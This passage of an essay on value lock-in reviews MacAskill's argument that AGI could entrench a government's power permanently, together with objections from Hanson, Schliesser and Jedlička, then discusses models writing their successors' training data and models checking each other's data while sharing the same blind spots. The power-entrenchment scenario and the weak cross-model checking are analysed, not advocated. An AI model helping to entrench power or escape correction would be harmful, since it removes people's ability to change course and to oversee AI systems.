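All of these developers were free to change their minds. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people may lose that freedom over much larger matters, such as which values guide society and who holds power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he suggests that some events this century could have effects lasting about as long as civilisation. He favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about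 its long-run future falls sharply. People might still be able to change it, but they almost certainly won't.

MacAskill compares history, with its many upheavals, to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. Rulers die, cannot choose the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, might remove these limits. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and army. It could store copies of the AGI's weights in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Digital minds would not age, and if most new minds were AI systems, their designers could give them preferences that would keep them from rebelling.

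A government would not have to achieve all this at once. If it secured its power for ten years, it might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 90 percent chance of success, the government would have a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, chance of surviving ten stages, which would last 10 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10,230 years in total. If every stage lasted only ten years, the same period would take 1,023 stages, and the chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁷. The argument assumes that stages can get longer without getting riskier, and nobody knows yet whether AGI would allow that.

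MacAskill's personal judgement is that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. The historical evidence is mostly about motives. The medieval crusade against the Cathars, for example, shows that rulers have tried to eliminate rival beliefs, but it provides little evidence about whether AGI could make such a victory permanent.

The economist Robin Hanson had objected to an earlier version of the idea, which appeared in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson accuses MacAskill of confusing two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and imposes fixed values. In the other, competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common, with nobody in charge. Hanson doubts that immortality would lead to either a takeover or stable values. Companies and nations can outlive their members, yet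 their values change, and software "consistently rots".

This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone. It is weaker against MacAskill's later proposal, in which a government checks each new version against a stored original, because stored weights do not change. But circumstances will change, and Claude's trouble with its 2023 principles suggests that fixed instructions can fit new situations badly. An AGI that reinterpreted its constitution to suit new situations might slowly change its meaning. Hanson also considers any takeover unlikely unless one AI gets far ahead of everyone else. The 2025 essay partly answers this by describing how lock-in could happen without a single ruler, through treaties that AGI enforces or military technology that always favours the defender.

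Hanson also objects to MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill wanted institutions strong enough to limit competition while people reflected on their values, but Hanson thinks such institutions could themselves lock values in. The same could happen with AI if a regulator made every developer use one approved constitution, because nobody could then discover its faults by comparing it with a rival's.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser questions MacAskill's picture of society as molten glass that will soon cool and set. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) describes the claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" as contentious. One of MacAskill's examples is the US Constitution, which gained eleven amendments by 1795 but only one between 1972 and 2022. The slowdown need not mean that the Constitution has become rigid, since people may be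 content with most of it or disagree about what to change.

Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, adds that MacAskill underestimates how deeply people disagree about morality. People will politically resist goals they find repugnant. Somebody will therefore probably want to undo almost any choice, but they may not have the power to. The argument is also weak for a society whose members were designed to agree. Several readers replied that values can be entrenched without being permanent, and MacAskill has no historical case that could settle the point, since no society has lasted long enough.

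In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) suggests that early technical and political choices may leave "foundational imprints" on later AI models, but that public opposition could also redirect AI's development. One of Jedlička's examples is that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, apparently because of Chinese regulation. Such a trait may last only as long as the regulation does, but developers may not be allowed to remove it before then.

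### Models that help to build their successors

The evidence that models already shape their successors comes mainly from training data. OpenAI's models wrote some of the examples that taught GPT-5.5 about goblins, and Claude writes training data based on its constitution. Anthropic also lists several Claude models among the constitution's authors.

Whether this strengthens inheritance depends on how much copying amplifies a trait and how much of it developers catch. Suppose that a trait appears in a share x of one model's answers, that training on those answers would multiply the share by a, and that a filter removes a fraction f of the examples with the trait. If the effect is proportional to the examples that remain, the next model's share is roughly

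a(1 − f)x.

If copying multiplies a trait by a factor a in each generation, and a filter removes a fraction f of the examples that carry it, the trait fades when f is greater than 1 − 1/a. At a = 1.5, the filter has to catch more than a third of those examples. If copying already weakens the trait, as it usually did when Roe and colleagues restarted each generation from the original weights, the trait fades without a filter.

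AI can also help people find faults. OpenAI used Codex to compare training answers with and without creature words, and the comparison pointed to the faulty reward. Models could run many comparisons that employees wouldn't have time for. This is a single case, though, and people had noticed the goblin habit before Codex helped explain it.

About four months passed between the first clear signs of goblins and the withdrawal of the Nerdy personality, long enough for the habit to reach GPT-5.4 and the training of GPT-5.5. METR's findings at Anthropic make it plausible that AI assistance could double the pace of releases. Twice as many generations would then inherit a fault before anyone found its cause, if investigations took as long as before. If investigations also became twice as fast, the number would stay the same.

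The effect of letting models write training code is more speculative. A model that has learned from thousands of existing programs would probably choose the usual tokenizer unless someone told it not to, strengthening a convention that people might otherwise reconsider. But it could also try far more alternatives than a human team if its developers asked it to.

When one model checks data that another model wrote, the faults they share would be the hardest to catch. A rival company's model might well flag unusually frequent mentions of goblins, but it would be less likely to flag text in which every tree is an oak, because it may have the same habit.
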